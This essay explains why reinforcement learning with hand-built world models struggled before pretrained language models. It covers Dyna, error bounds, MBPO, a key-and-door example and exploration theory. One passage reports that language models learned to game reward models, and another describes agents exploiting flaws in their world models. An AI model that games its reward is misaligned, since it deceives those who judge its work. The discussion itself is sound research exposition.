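# Why reinforcement learning with hand-built world models fell short before large pretrained models

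## The claim about missing concepts and its rival explanations

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In the 2010s, RL produced agents that beat the world's best Go players and a champion team at the video game Dota 2, but none that could find their way around ordinary websites. Developers built such agents only once they applied RL to large language models, networks that had already learned to predict huge amounts of text.

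There are several competing explanations for why reinforcement learning with hand-built world models fell short. One is that the earlier agents lacked concepts such as "search box" and "shopping basket", and that acquiring such concepts is the hard part of learning to act. Others are that rewards were scarce, the agents' predictions were wrong, budgets were small, or the training tasks were poor. These explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because several of these problems eased at the same time, and seeing where they disagree takes some vocabulary.

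### How an agent learns from reward

Suppose an agent has to buy a train ticket on a railway's website. At each step it observes the screen (the state, $s_t$) and picks an action $a_t$, such as clicking a button or typing a letter. The site responds with a new screen, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. In the simplest setup, the reward is 1 when the right ticket arrives and 0 at every other step, so the reward is sparse. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. After each batch of rollouts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that came before a reward more likely.

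Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, write the quantity that the agent tries to maximise as

$$J_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

where $K$ is the length of the rollout and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a ticket that arrives twelve steps from now is worth about 0.89 today. Nothing in the formula requires the agent to know what a ticket is.

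An agent can do better than blind trial and error if it has a world model, which is anything it can use to predict the results of its actions. Moerland and colleagues define a model by the kind of access it gives. An agent with a model can predict what would happen if it pressed "Pay" before choosing a date, then return to the same screen and predict the result of pressing a different button. An agent without one has to press the button and continue from wherever that leads. Model-free RL learns what to do directly from such experience, while model-based RL uses a world model to plan ahead or to generate imaginary rollouts for the agent to practise on.

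The simplest learned world model is a table of counts. If the agent has pressed "Search" on the home page ten times and reached the results page nine times, the table gives that outcome a probability of 0.9:

$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''} n(s,a,s'')}$$

Here $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of times action $a$ in state $s$ led to state $s'$. Tables like this were popular in early model-based RL, according to Moerland and colleagues, but their size grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. If thirty yes-or-no facts describe a screen, there are more than a billion possible screens. The table is also useless on a site the agent has never visited, because it has no rows for that site's screens.

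A neural network can avoid both problems if it forms concepts, which are internal variables that track something useful for prediction or choice, such as "search box" or "sold out". The agent can then use what it learned about search boxes on the railway's site when it visits an airline's. But an untrained network has no such variables, and which ones it forms depends on what it trains on.

In pretraining, developers have a network predict large amounts of text, images or video before they give it any task. They call the result a base model. A network that has to predict the next word of a traveller's complaint will do better if it has something like the concept "sold out". The network's knowledge and tendencies when RL begins are its pretrained prior, a term from statistics, where a prior is what one believes before seeing the data.

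### The claim, and two authors who come close to it

The claim about missing concepts is that learning concepts takes far more effort than learning to act on them through RL. A rich domain has many kinds of objects, long sequences of actions and no complete list of rules. An agent that starts by acting at random there almost never does anything worth reinforcing, so it learns almost nothing. Researchers hoped that world models would help, but the ones they built by hand contained too few of the concepts that matter. Training a network to predict text takes a great deal of computation but gives it many concepts, and a comparatively small amount of RL is then enough to turn them into useful behaviour.

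People who argue this way point out that training a base model has usually taken far more computing power than the fine-tuning that follows. They also cite early deep learning research, in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others found that a network learned a labelled task better if it had first trained on unlabelled data. The argument from computing power has weakened. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, repeats a guess that RL takes 20% of training compute and allows that the share could exceed half. As a commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out, the split is weak evidence anyway, because a company will keep moving compute into RL until the last hour of either kind of training brings the same gain.

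Shunyu Yao, who has worked on OpenAI's web-browsing agents, had made a similar case in April 2025. *The Second Half* (Yao, 2025) divides RL into algorithms, environments and priors. For a long time researchers worked on algorithms and treated the other two as fixed. Then OpenAI turned to environments, with projects such as Universe, which tried to turn ordinary computer use into a game. By Yao's account, RL then succeeded at Dota and with robotic hands, but it never came close to solving web navigation, and its agents could not transfer from one domain to another. Yao argues that they lacked priors, which language pretraining could supply without any RL. He concludes that the field had its priorities backwards, and that priors deserved the most attention and algorithms the least.

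A reader in the Hacker News discussion of *The Second Half* objected that OpenAI's Dota agent had played a simplified version of the game against professionals who had no time to study it. If so, RL's record before pretraining was even narrower than Yao acknowledges, which if anything supports the argument.

One result from Yao's own research fits the claim about concepts less well. In 2019 Yao built CALM, an agent for text adventure games, on top of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. CALM therefore had a pretrained prior, but it still needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not carry over to new ones. If shaping behaviour takes little training once a model has the concepts, CALM should not have had these problems, unless GPT-2 was too small to have the concepts.

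Yao argues that people do well at an unfamiliar game because they can stop and think, whereas an agent like CALM could only issue commands. Letting an agent write out its reasoning before it acts is a strange remedy in classical RL theory, because it adds unlimited options that don't affect the outside world. Yao compares this to choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars, after someone has added infinitely many empty ones. The extra options help only if pretraining has already given the agent a sense of which thoughts tend to be useful, so a prior has to contain ways of thinking as well as concepts.

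A pretrained model may contain habits of action as well as concepts. Byrnes, who attributes most of what language models can do to their imitation of human text, gives the example of a base model that continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. If such a model is connected to tools, the continuation becomes a step towards a goal. If pretraining largely works by instilling such habits, then RL on a pretrained model takes little compute because much of the behaviour is already in place, and the small amount of compute is poor evidence that concepts were the hard part. A clean test would need a network that had learned to predict some world without ever seeing anyone act competently in it.

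### Two meanings of "handmade"

The complaint that handmade world models did not work can refer to two kinds of model. In a hand-written model, people specify the objects, variables and rules themselves, as they do when they program the rules of chess into a chess program. In a learned model, people design the network and decide what it has to predict, but the network learns to make those predictions from data. Moerland and colleagues make much the same distinction between known and learned models. Their example of RL with a known model is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which plans with the exact rules of the game and learns only how to play well. For RL with a learned model, they give Dyna, a 1991 method that also learns the rules.

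Nobody can write down every object and rule that matters on the web, and a hand-written model lacked whatever its programmers left out. According to Yao's slides *Language Agents*, rule-based agents take millions of lines from domain experts and still generalise poorly. Defending the claim about missing concepts here would require showing that hand-written models broke down where they were incomplete, and that filling the gaps helped.

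Nobody left concepts out of the learned models. A large enough network could in principle have formed the concept "search box", so if it did not, the reason must lie in its size or its training. Perhaps the agent had only ever seen one environment, or perhaps the training objective gave as much weight to predicting the background pixels as to predicting the button. The defence of the claim therefore has to be about data and objectives, and the obvious experiment is to train the same kind of network on much broader data. If that works, the human-designed architecture was never the problem, and "handmade" is the wrong word to describe the models' flaw.

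An agent that plans with a learned model also has to allow for errors in the model, as Moerland and colleagues note, while an agent with a known model does not. But a hand-written model counts as known only if it is correct. A hand-written model of the railway's website would become incorrect as soon as the company redesigned its booking page.

### The rival explanations

A rival explanation is that the earlier agents failed because rewards were too sparse for them to find by exploring, regardless of what they understood. If the ticket-buying agent must take twelve correct actions in a row and each screen offers fifty possible actions, choosing at random succeeds about once in 2.4 × 10²⁰ attempts. At a million attempts a second, the first success would take nearly eight million years on average. Until then, every rollout earns zero reward and the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

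But concepts also help with exploration. An agent that recognises a date field and a payment button might narrow the fifty options to two, and would then succeed once in 4,096 attempts. So pretrained agents' success at finding rewards favours neither explanation. A better test would give an agent without pretraining an easier search, for example by rewarding each correct step, or by starting it one click from the end and moving the start back as it improves. If exploration was the main obstacle, this agent should end up about as capable as a pretrained one. If missing concepts were the main obstacle, it should master the railway's site but fail on the airline's.

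**Compounding error.** Specialists in model-based RL have long worried about mistakes in the model. A learned model usually predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as the input for the next, so that, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains, a model that is accurate from one moment to the next can still go badly wrong over a long stretch. According to *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), compounding errors can leave a model "useless for planning". Planning makes matters worse because an agent that searches a flawed model for the most rewarding plan may exploit the flaws, a problem that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls model exploitation. For example, if a model of the railway's site wrongly predicts that pressing "Back" twice produces a free ticket, the agent might choose that as its best plan.

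Researchers have found partial remedies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method called MBPO that keeps its imagined rollouts short, and a later extension that sets their length by how uncertain the model is. Other researchers train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* judges that none of this eliminates the problem. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) disagrees with the concern about long rollouts. It observes that many practitioners use them successfully, and argues that they can give better estimates of future reward than model-free methods do. The paper grants that the error grows exponentially for a fixed sequence of actions, but a policy chooses each action based on where the agent has ended up.

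If compounding error was the main trouble, an agent should do worse the further ahead it plans, and should recover when it plans with an exact simulator. Model-free agents should have avoided the trouble entirely, because they never plan inside a model. But the algorithms that Yao lists from the years before pretraining are all model-free, and by Yao's account RL came nowhere near solving computer use in those years. Compounding error might explain why world models failed to fix RL's shortcomings, but something else must have caused those shortcomings.

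**Too little compute or experience.** Perhaps the earlier agents fell short only because of their scale. AlphaZero is the best evidence for this view. Byrnes points out that it surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs, so RL can build knowledge on a large scale without human examples. A commenter replied that Go has properties that many other domains lack. For example, a program can play millions of games of Go against itself, and the winner of each is certain.

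Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, think that training should use reward from the beginning. They gave language models algorithmic tasks in esoteric programming languages and found that the models' reasoning overfits their training data and transfers poorly. If they are right, a pretrained agent should struggle when a familiar idea, such as a loop, appears in unfamiliar notation, and an agent trained with reward from the start should do better.

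If the scale explanation is right, an agent without pretraining should keep improving as its experience grows, and should eventually manage rich domains with no human text. The claim about missing concepts is similar, because an RL agent with enough experience will form concepts too. The dispute is therefore partly about how much compute this takes. Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect prediction to need less. Prediction gives feedback on every word or word fragment, while RL often gives a single success-or-failure signal at the end of a long rollout. A useful test would compare the two methods using the same amount of compute.

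One rival explanation is that the environments and reward functions were poor. In August 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that nobody had yet convincingly shown real RL on a language model in an open domain at scale, because actual rewards are hard to come by. A game of Go has a winner, but summarising an article has no obvious objective reward. Companies used reward models, which score answers by what human raters seem to like, but language models soon learned to game them. These language models already had everything that pretraining could give them, so their trouble with RL is a problem for the claim about missing concepts.

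Sixteen months later Willison quoted Karpathy again, this time saying that RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers, had become a major stage of training during 2025. Karpathy said models were learning problem-solving strategies from math and code puzzles. Base models had also improved by then, so the timing suggests but doesn't prove that verifiable rewards made the difference.

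Byrnes argues that, to the extent that a language model's abilities come from imitation, it should do best where there are human data and human concepts to learn from. To the extent that they come from RLVR, it should do best where a program can check the result. Debugging software offers both, so success at it doesn't show which explanation is right. Tasks that offer only one are more informative, such as giving personal advice, which has many human examples but no checker, or solving a checkable puzzle unlike anything people have written about. In July 2026, Byrnes could not recall any demonstration that checkable rewards are enough in a domain arbitrarily far from human thought.

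**Hand-written models worked where they were complete.** One could also dispute part of the premise by arguing that success depends on whether a model's rules are complete and correct, and hardly at all on how many situations they generate. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, but its rules fit on a page, and AlphaZero planned with exactly those rules. If this is right, an agent with an exact model of a large, untidy domain should do well without pretraining.

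An incomplete model is a different problem from missing concepts, because a model can be complete without containing the concepts people use to reason about it. The rules of Go fully describe the game in terms of stones and captures, but they don't mention weak groups, ladders or the other notions that players reason with. AlphaZero's network had to form whatever it needed on its own. Anyone who thinks that concepts are the hard part therefore has to explain why the web should be different from Go.

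Hand-built world models may have fallen short partly because much of the knowledge that tasks require lies outside the simulator. A saved copy of a railway's website, which an agent can reset and replay without limit, is an exact model of that site, but it contains nothing about what a passenger means by "the first train home after the concert". If complete rules are enough, an agent trained from scratch on such a copy should learn to buy tickets as reliably as AlphaZero plays Go. If missing concepts are the obstacle, it should handle requests that name a station and a time but fail on those that require knowledge of concerts.

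## Theory: how a world model helps an agent and where its errors enter

A world model lets an agent replace some of its real experience with predictions. On small problems, it is easy to measure how much less real experience the agent needs. When the model's predictions are slightly off, theory gives a precise limit on how much worse the agent can perform. That limit does not cover a model that lacks a variable the task depends on, and an agent that relies on such a model can fail no matter how much experience, computation or reward it gets.

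### Dyna: practising inside a learned model

Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is one of the simplest agents that learns a model and practises with it. A common version builds on Q-learning, a model-free method that stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state. The number estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. After each real step, the agent corrects its estimate:

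$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one that uses the observed reward.

Suppose buying a train ticket takes four correct clicks, one each on the home page, the results page, the seat map and the payment page, and only the last click earns a reward of 1. Let $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, with every estimate starting at zero. In the first successful rollout, the estimates for the first three clicks stay at zero, because those clicks lead to pages whose estimates are still zero. The fourth click raises the estimate for "Pay" to 1. In the second rollout, the estimate for the click on the seat map becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the payment page now has a value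 of 1. The third rollout raises the estimate for the click on the results page to 0.81, and the fourth raises the estimate for the click on the home page to 0.729. The agent therefore has to buy four tickets before its estimate for the first click rises above zero.

Dyna gets more out of each ticket by repeating a cycle:

1. The agent acts on the real site and observes the reward and the next page.
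2. It updates $Q$ for the action it just took.
3. It adds the outcome to its model, which can be a simple table of counts.
4. It rehearses $k$ times. Each time it picks a page and an action, looks up what the model predicts, and applies the same update to the prediction.

After one purchase, the model contains all four clicks. If the agent then rehearses the seat map, the results page and the home page in that order, the three imagined updates have the same effect as three more purchases. If it picks among the four pages at random, it needs twelve rehearsals on average to update those three pages in that order.

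In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested a variant of Dyna in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid. Halfway through its second trip, an agent without rehearsal had learned only the last step before the goal, while an agent that rehearsed 100 times per real step had learned many more. By the end of that trip, the rehearsing agent had learned a route to the goal from near the start, and by its fourth trip it generally followed the shortest path.

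Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, give figures for a larger grid with 3,277 states. They counted how many real steps and how many updates each method needed before it settled on the best policy:

| Method | Real steps | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 531,000 | 531,000 |
| Dyna | 62,000 | 3,055,000 |
| Prioritised sweeping | 28,000 | 1,010,000 |

On this grid, Dyna needed less than an eighth of Q-learning's experience but about six times the computation. Prioritised sweeping refines Dyna by focusing simulated updates on the states where they matter most. When a state's estimated value changes sharply, the agent works backwards to update the states that lead to it. This method needed about a nineteenth of Q-learning's experience and twice the computation.

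A model helps an agent learn faster from a reward it has found, but the agent must first find the reward. All three methods in the table explored optimistically, treating every unvisited state as if it were the goal. Kaelbling and colleagues show an environment, devised by Steven Whitehead, in which an agent that moves at random needs on the order of $2^n$ steps to reach the goal once, while an optimistic agent needs on the order of $n^2$. For $n = 20$, the random agent needs roughly a million steps and the optimistic agent about 400.

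Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a parallel design in 1990, with neural networks for both the policy and the model. Because this model is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in its action would alter the predicted reward, and adjust its policy to increase that reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists Dyna and differentiable world models as the two 1990 origins of model-based RL.

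### How small errors add up

Sutton's 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes planning with models that are often incorrect, and the earlier paper includes two tests of an outdated model. In one, Sutton blocked the path that the agents had learned and opened a longer one. The agents that used Q-learning reliably found the new path after about 800 steps, because bumping into the barrier corrected their models. In the other test, Sutton opened a shortcut and left the old path in place. Only an agent with a bonus for trying actions it had not tried in a long time found the shortcut. The other agents kept to the old path, where nothing they experienced corrected their outdated models.

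How much can a wrong model mislead an agent about its prospects? The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ really earns from state $s$, and let $\hat V^\pi(s)$ be what it earns inside the model. Then

$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

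The model's predicted reward is never wrong by more than $\epsilon_R$. Each state has a transition error, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest of these errors. If the model at worst moves 1% of the probability from the right page to a wrong one, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02.

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter to the agent. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100, so no policy can earn more than 100 in total. If the model's rewards are off by 0.01 and its transitions are exact, the estimate of that total is off by at most 1. If the rewards are exact and 1% of each transition is wrong, the lemma's bound on the error is 99. Transition errors matter more because their effect grows with the square of the effective horizon, as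 *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

An error of 99 out of 100 would make the model useless, but the lemma is too pessimistic. The usual proof adds up a fresh error at every step, and after enough steps it has misplaced more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted futures overlap. At each step they keep at least $1 - \epsilon_T/2$ of their previous overlap. With a 1% error, they still share at least 90% of their probability after ten steps, 61% after fifty and 37% after a hundred. Adding up the reward gives a better bound:

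$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

For the same 1% error, this bound is about 50. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it exactly. In the real environment, their agent stays in a good state forever and collects a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a 1% chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. The real discounted total is 100, and the model predicts about 50.

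This case is so bad because the slip is permanent. If the agent in the model could return to the good state on the next step, the same 1% error would lower the prediction only from 100 to about 99. Short-term accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead an agent can safely plan, since much depends on whether mistakes cancel out or persist. Both kinds occur on websites, where wrongly predicting a menu wastes a click but wrongly predicting a payment can ruin the whole plan.

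*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because such bounds are tight, better mathematics cannot make up for a poor model, so improvements have to come from changing what the model learns to get right.

### Why agents find their models' mistakes, and how short rollouts help

The bounds above concern a fixed policy. An agent that uses its model to choose a policy can lose twice as much, as Lobel and Parr show, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one that the agent picks instead. In the example with a 1% error, the bound guarantees almost nothing, because the agent could lose up to 99.5 of a possible 100.

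Choosing between plans also makes otherwise harmless errors harmful. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 50, and its model misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. The errors average zero, but the agent picks the plan with the highest predicted value, typically about 66. With a million plans, that value rises to about 74. The agent gets 50 either way, so searching more plans only makes its prediction less accurate. If the model's errors happen to favour bad plans, model exploitation also leads the agent to worse choices.

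*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known remedy, MBPO (model-based policy optimisation). The agent picks a state it has visited and simulates only $k$ steps from there, rather than the whole task from the beginning. Thousands of these short branches can cover a long task while each stays within $k$ steps of real data. Dyna is the special case with $k = 1$.

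The right length depends on a trade-off. Short branches start from states that an earlier version of the policy visited, and those states may not be where the current policy would go. Longer branches correct for this but accumulate the model's errors. In one version of their analysis, the possible gap between real and predicted reward simplifies to

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

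where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how much the policy has changed, and $\epsilon_m$ measures the model's one-step error under the new policy. Making the branches one step longer pays as long as $\epsilon_m$ is smaller than $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy change of 0.05 and a model error of 0.04, the best length is 23 steps. With a model error of 0.06, the agent should not use the model at all.

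Janner and colleagues had first derived a more cautious bound, based on the worst case for a model's accuracy after the policy changes. Under that bound, using the model is never justified. They then measured how quickly their models' errors grew as the policy changed, and found that the errors grew more slowly when the models had more training data. The case for using a learned model therefore depends on measuring how well it generalises, because the theory alone does not establish this.

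In experiments on simulated robots, MBPO did as well on a four-legged walker after 300,000 steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. For a one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the branches from 1 step to 15 during training, though a constant length of 1 kept much of the benefit. On this 1,000-step task, branches of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively. Janner and colleagues also gave the model-free method as many updates per real step as MBPO, and it learned only slightly faster than before, so MBPO's advantage came from its model.

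They also looked for model exploitation. On the hopper, the model's predicted rewards for a policy closely tracked the real ones, and across the tasks the models tended to underestimate reward. So model exploitation is avoidable with short enough branches, at least on these robots. Controlling compounding error made learning up to ten times faster, but MBPO's final performance only about matched that of the best model-free methods, and it learned no task that model-free agents could not already learn. This is evidence against compounding error being the main reason earlier agents were so narrow.

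### A wrong number and a missing variable

The simulation lemma assumes that the model has the same states as the world and errs only in some of its probabilities. More data can usually correct these errors. Leaving out a variable causes a different problem, which a very small grid world can show.

An agent starts at a junction. The goal is behind a locked door to the east. A key is in a dead end to the north, and the agent picks it up on arrival. Moving east from the junction takes the agent to the goal if it has the key, and otherwise leaves it where it is. The solution takes three moves: north, south, east.

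Now suppose the agent knows its position but not whether it has the key. A fixed rule based on position gives the same move every time the agent is at the junction. Every such rule fails, because the agent has to go north from there to fetch the key and later east through the door. If the move is always east, the agent pushes against the locked door forever. If it is always north, the agent fetches the key, comes back and goes north again. With any other move, the agent never reaches the key.

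Changing the reward does not help. A designer could reward the agent for picking up the key, returning to the junction, or standing near the door. These rewards would change which rule training favours, but they would not add a successful rule to the list. A better algorithm or a thousand times the computing power would not add one either.

Moving at random can partly make up for a lack of memory. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example with two states that look the same to the agent. Every deterministic rule without memory fails there, but an agent that moves at random eventually reaches the goal. Random moves work in the key world as well. If the agent always leaves the dead end and chooses between north and east at the junction with the best possible odds, it needs 5.8 moves on average instead of 3.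 This works only because the agent can recover from a wrong move. If a wrong move at the junction ended the rollout, the agent would have to pick north the first time and east the second, and its chance of doing so would be at most one in four. With ten such doors in a row, it would succeed about once in a million attempts.

A learned model that tracks only position does not help either. Suppose the agent gathers data by going north from the junction with probability $p$ and east otherwise, and starts again whenever it reaches the goal. On average it pushes against the locked door $(1-p)/p$ times before it fetches the key, and then it goes through the door once. So the share of eastward moves that succeed in its table of counts approaches $p$. With more data, the agent becomes more certain of this number, which depends on its own habits and not on how the door works.

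An agent that plans with this table, having gathered its data with $p = 0.5$, will conclude that the door opens on half of all attempts, so it will keep pushing. Each failure lowers the estimate a little. But the table gives the door the same chance of opening before and after a visit to the dead end, so the detour always looks like a waste of time. Short rollouts do not help, because the model is already wrong about the next step.

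Adding one yes-or-no variable for the key solves the problem, because the agent can now distinguish the junction with the key from the junction without it. After a few trips, its table contains only zeros and ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning gives a value of 1 to going east with the key, 0.9 to leaving the dead end with it, and 0.81 to going north without it. An agent with a memory could also form the variable itself, since it has the key exactly when it has visited the dead end. Agents such as Dreamer and MuZero learn their internal variables from data, so they could in principle discover this one. Object-based hand-written models contain it if their programmers thought to include keys.

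Websites have many such variables. The same railway home page may or may not allow a purchase, depending on whether the agent has logged in, whether its session has expired and whether there is already a ticket in its basket. The key world proves that an agent can fail because it lacks one concept, even when it has everything else it needs, but not that the agents of the 2010s failed for this reason. Any programmer could have fixed the problem in the key world by adding a single variable, and an agent with a memory and enough varied experience might have found that variable without help.

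### What a capable agent must know about its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent cannot handle a wide enough range of goals without a world model, and so cannot avoid a model's errors. This applies even to model-free agents, which most of the well-known agents of the 2010s were. If an agent can reliably achieve many multi-step goals in an environment, anyone who can give it goals and watch what it does can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. The agent's policy must therefore contain them in some form, even if nobody gave the agent a model or trained it to predict anything.

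The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose pressing "Search" on the home page leads to the results page 90% of the time. Someone asks the agent to press it 100 times, and to declare through its first action whether it will aim to reach the results page at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. A competent agent will choose "more than $r$" when $r$ is 50 and "at most $r$" when $r$ is 97. It switches when $r$ is around 90, which reveals the probability. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model.

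A real agent makes mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate $\delta$: for every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. The reconstructed probability $\hat P$ then differs from the true one by at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With a true probability of 0.9 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.14 for $n = 11$ and 0.045 for $n = 101$, so longer goals require more exact knowledge. But Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent need not contain any information about the probabilities if it is concerned only with the immediate result of its next action.

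They also tried the method on trained agents, in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals. The reconstruction still worked, and its average error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The theorem applies only if the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible actions. The key world qualifies only if the game puts the key back after each success. The agent must also follow a deterministic policy and observe the full state, so every relevant variable must already be on the list, as it is at the end of the key example.

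Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Cifuentes extends the result to random policies and to agents that see only part of the state, as long as the failure rate is below one half. But the goals in that proof refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead recover a model of the agent's observations, assuming that the environment can start over.

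These proofs depend on the agent handling a wide range of goals. RL agents have usually trained on a single reward, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much the best policy for one reward reveals about the environment. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, the answer is $n \log_2 m$ bits for $n$ states and $m$ actions. With 3,277 states and four actions, this is 6,554 bits, or less than a kilobyte. The policy records little beyond which of the four actions is best in each state. An agent could therefore master one game under one reward without a full model of that game. On this view, narrow training tasks could explain the early agents' narrowness as easily as any difficulty in forming concepts could.

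*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and uses it to argue for training language models to predict their environments. Richens and colleagues likewise see it as a reason to build agents with explicit models. The theorem supports these proposals less than it seems to, because it shows only that a capable agent's policy contains a model. It doesn't show that the agent plans with the model, or whether training on prediction or on reward is the more efficient way to acquire one.

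The theorem also covers only new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier shown that an agent needs a causal model, meaning knowledge of which variables influence which, to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in the environment itself. Richens and colleagues point out that this is strictly more than their theorem requires. An agent could carry out every possible request on the railway's website, and so contain an accurate model of it, without having learned anything that would help it on the airline's.

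## Theory: how much a reward can teach compared with prediction

A capable agent's policy must contain some model of its world, which the agent could learn either through prediction or from reward. On a long task, an untrained agent learns very little from reward, because nearly every attempt fails and an expected failure provides little information.

### Why random exploration fails on long tasks

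The standard example is the combination lock, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes as a chain of states. In each state, a good action moves the agent one state along the chain and a bad action ends the rollout. Only the end of the chain gives a reward. Suppose the chain has 20 states, each with one good action and nine bad ones. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability

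$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{20} = 10^{-20}$$

Now suppose the agent has a prior that picks the good action 90% of the time. It then opens the lock with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, or about once in eight attempts. The prior makes each choice nine times as likely to be right, so over 20 choices it multiplies the success rate by $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$.

Many classic agents explored by ε-greedy, usually taking the action they rated highest and occasionally a random one. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) shows that with a sparse reward, exploring this way takes on the order of $A^H$ attempts, where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ is the number of steps. Extra rewards along the way can remove the problem, but they can also make an agent worse. In one of the paper's examples, a trail of small rewards leads the agent into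 a corner, where it gets stuck.

Better exploration can also remove the problem. According to *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), efficient exploration has to aim at informative actions and stay consistent over many steps. An agent that remembers how far it has got along the chain can return there and try a new action. It fails at most nine times in each state, so it opens the lock within 181 attempts.

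*PC-PG* (2020) tested an agent of this kind on a harder lock, which has two chains, ten actions per state and a small penalty for every step forward. PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, solved this lock only when it was two steps long, because on longer locks it learned from the penalties to end the rollout early. The agent with directed exploration solved the lock at every length in every run.

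So a sparse reward alone does not prevent an agent without pretraining from learning. But the figure of 181 attempts depends on the agent recognizing when it has returned to a state. This is easy on a numbered chain but hard on the web, where a new headline or advertisement makes almost every screen different from the last. An agent that seeks out new screens could spend its time reloading a news page. To explore usefully, it has to know which differences matter, and that requires something like concepts.

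### What one attempt teaches

Information theory measures how much an outcome teaches by how surprising it is. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail reward gives it on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per attempt. The first term is the contribution of successes, which are very informative when they are rare, and the second is the contribution of failures. For the 20-step lock, the formula gives:

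| Chance of a good choice at each step | Chance of success | Average attempts per success | Most that one attempt teaches, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1 million | 0.00002 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 | 0.53 |
| 97% | 54% | 2 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 | 0.68 |

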